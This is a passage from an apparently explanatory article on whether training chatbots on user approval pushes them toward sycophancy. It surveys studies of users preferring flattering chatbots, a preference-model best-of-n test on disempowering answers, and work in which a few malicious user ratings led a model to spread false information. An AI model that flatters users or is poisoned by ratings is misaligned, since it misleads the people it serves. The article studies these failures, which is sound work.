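In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with chatbots of different characters. They rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. An ordinary chatbot without special instructions did not differ significantly from the sycophantic ones. Perhaps extra flattery doesn't raise ratings, or perhaps ordinary chatbots already flatter users a lot. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The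 models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average, which supports the second explanation.

People can recognise flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones, a very large difference for a psychological study. But Cheng and colleagues' participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. People absorbed in their own quarrels may not consider whether a chatbot is flattering them, and a thumbs button doesn't prompt them to.

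### From ratings to a trained model

None of these studies of real people trained a model, so they show what a reward based on approval would favour, not what such training would produce. Training can amplify a modest preference into a large effect. Suppose a reward model learned that users prefer flattery to criticism 59% of the time. By the comparison formula, flattery would then score about 0.36 points higher. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no other reward, training would raise a model's rate of flattery from 5% to about two-thirds.

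Companies use other rewards, and Sharma and colleagues tested one: a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They invented 360 prompts likely to draw disempowering answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The preference model then picked the best answer from larger and larger sets of these, which imitates stronger and stronger training on its scores.

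The share of disempowering answers among the reward model's picks didn't change much. Unlike users' ratings, this reward model didn't favor such answers, but it didn't penalize them either. That matters if a company adds a second reward for users' approval, because when the main reward scores two answers equally, even a small approval reward decides between them. The grader that labelled the answers was also noisy, and sometimes treated the same advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

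The researchers write that users' ratings could create bad incentives "if such feedback is used to train preference models". They don't say in that sentence whether Anthropic uses the ratings that way.

Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear. The share increased sharply around June, shortly after Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out, which is consistent with a model learning from approval. However, the rise continued over several months instead of coming all at once with the new models. It could also have happened because people became more willing to confide in Claude, or because better models drew fewer complaints about simple failures.

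Measurements of the models suggest that sycophancy isn't generally rising. Anthropic reports that it has declined across generations of Claude. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models from several developers on two measures and found no substantial upward trend. But companies now train against flattery, so users' approval may still be pushing models towards it.

More recent training experiments have studied users who intend harm. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that users with no special access, who could only rate a model's answers, could make it spread false information with a small number of malicious ratings. Those ratings changed what the model told everyone, whereas Williams and colleagues' chatbot behaved worst with the users who rewarded it for doing so.
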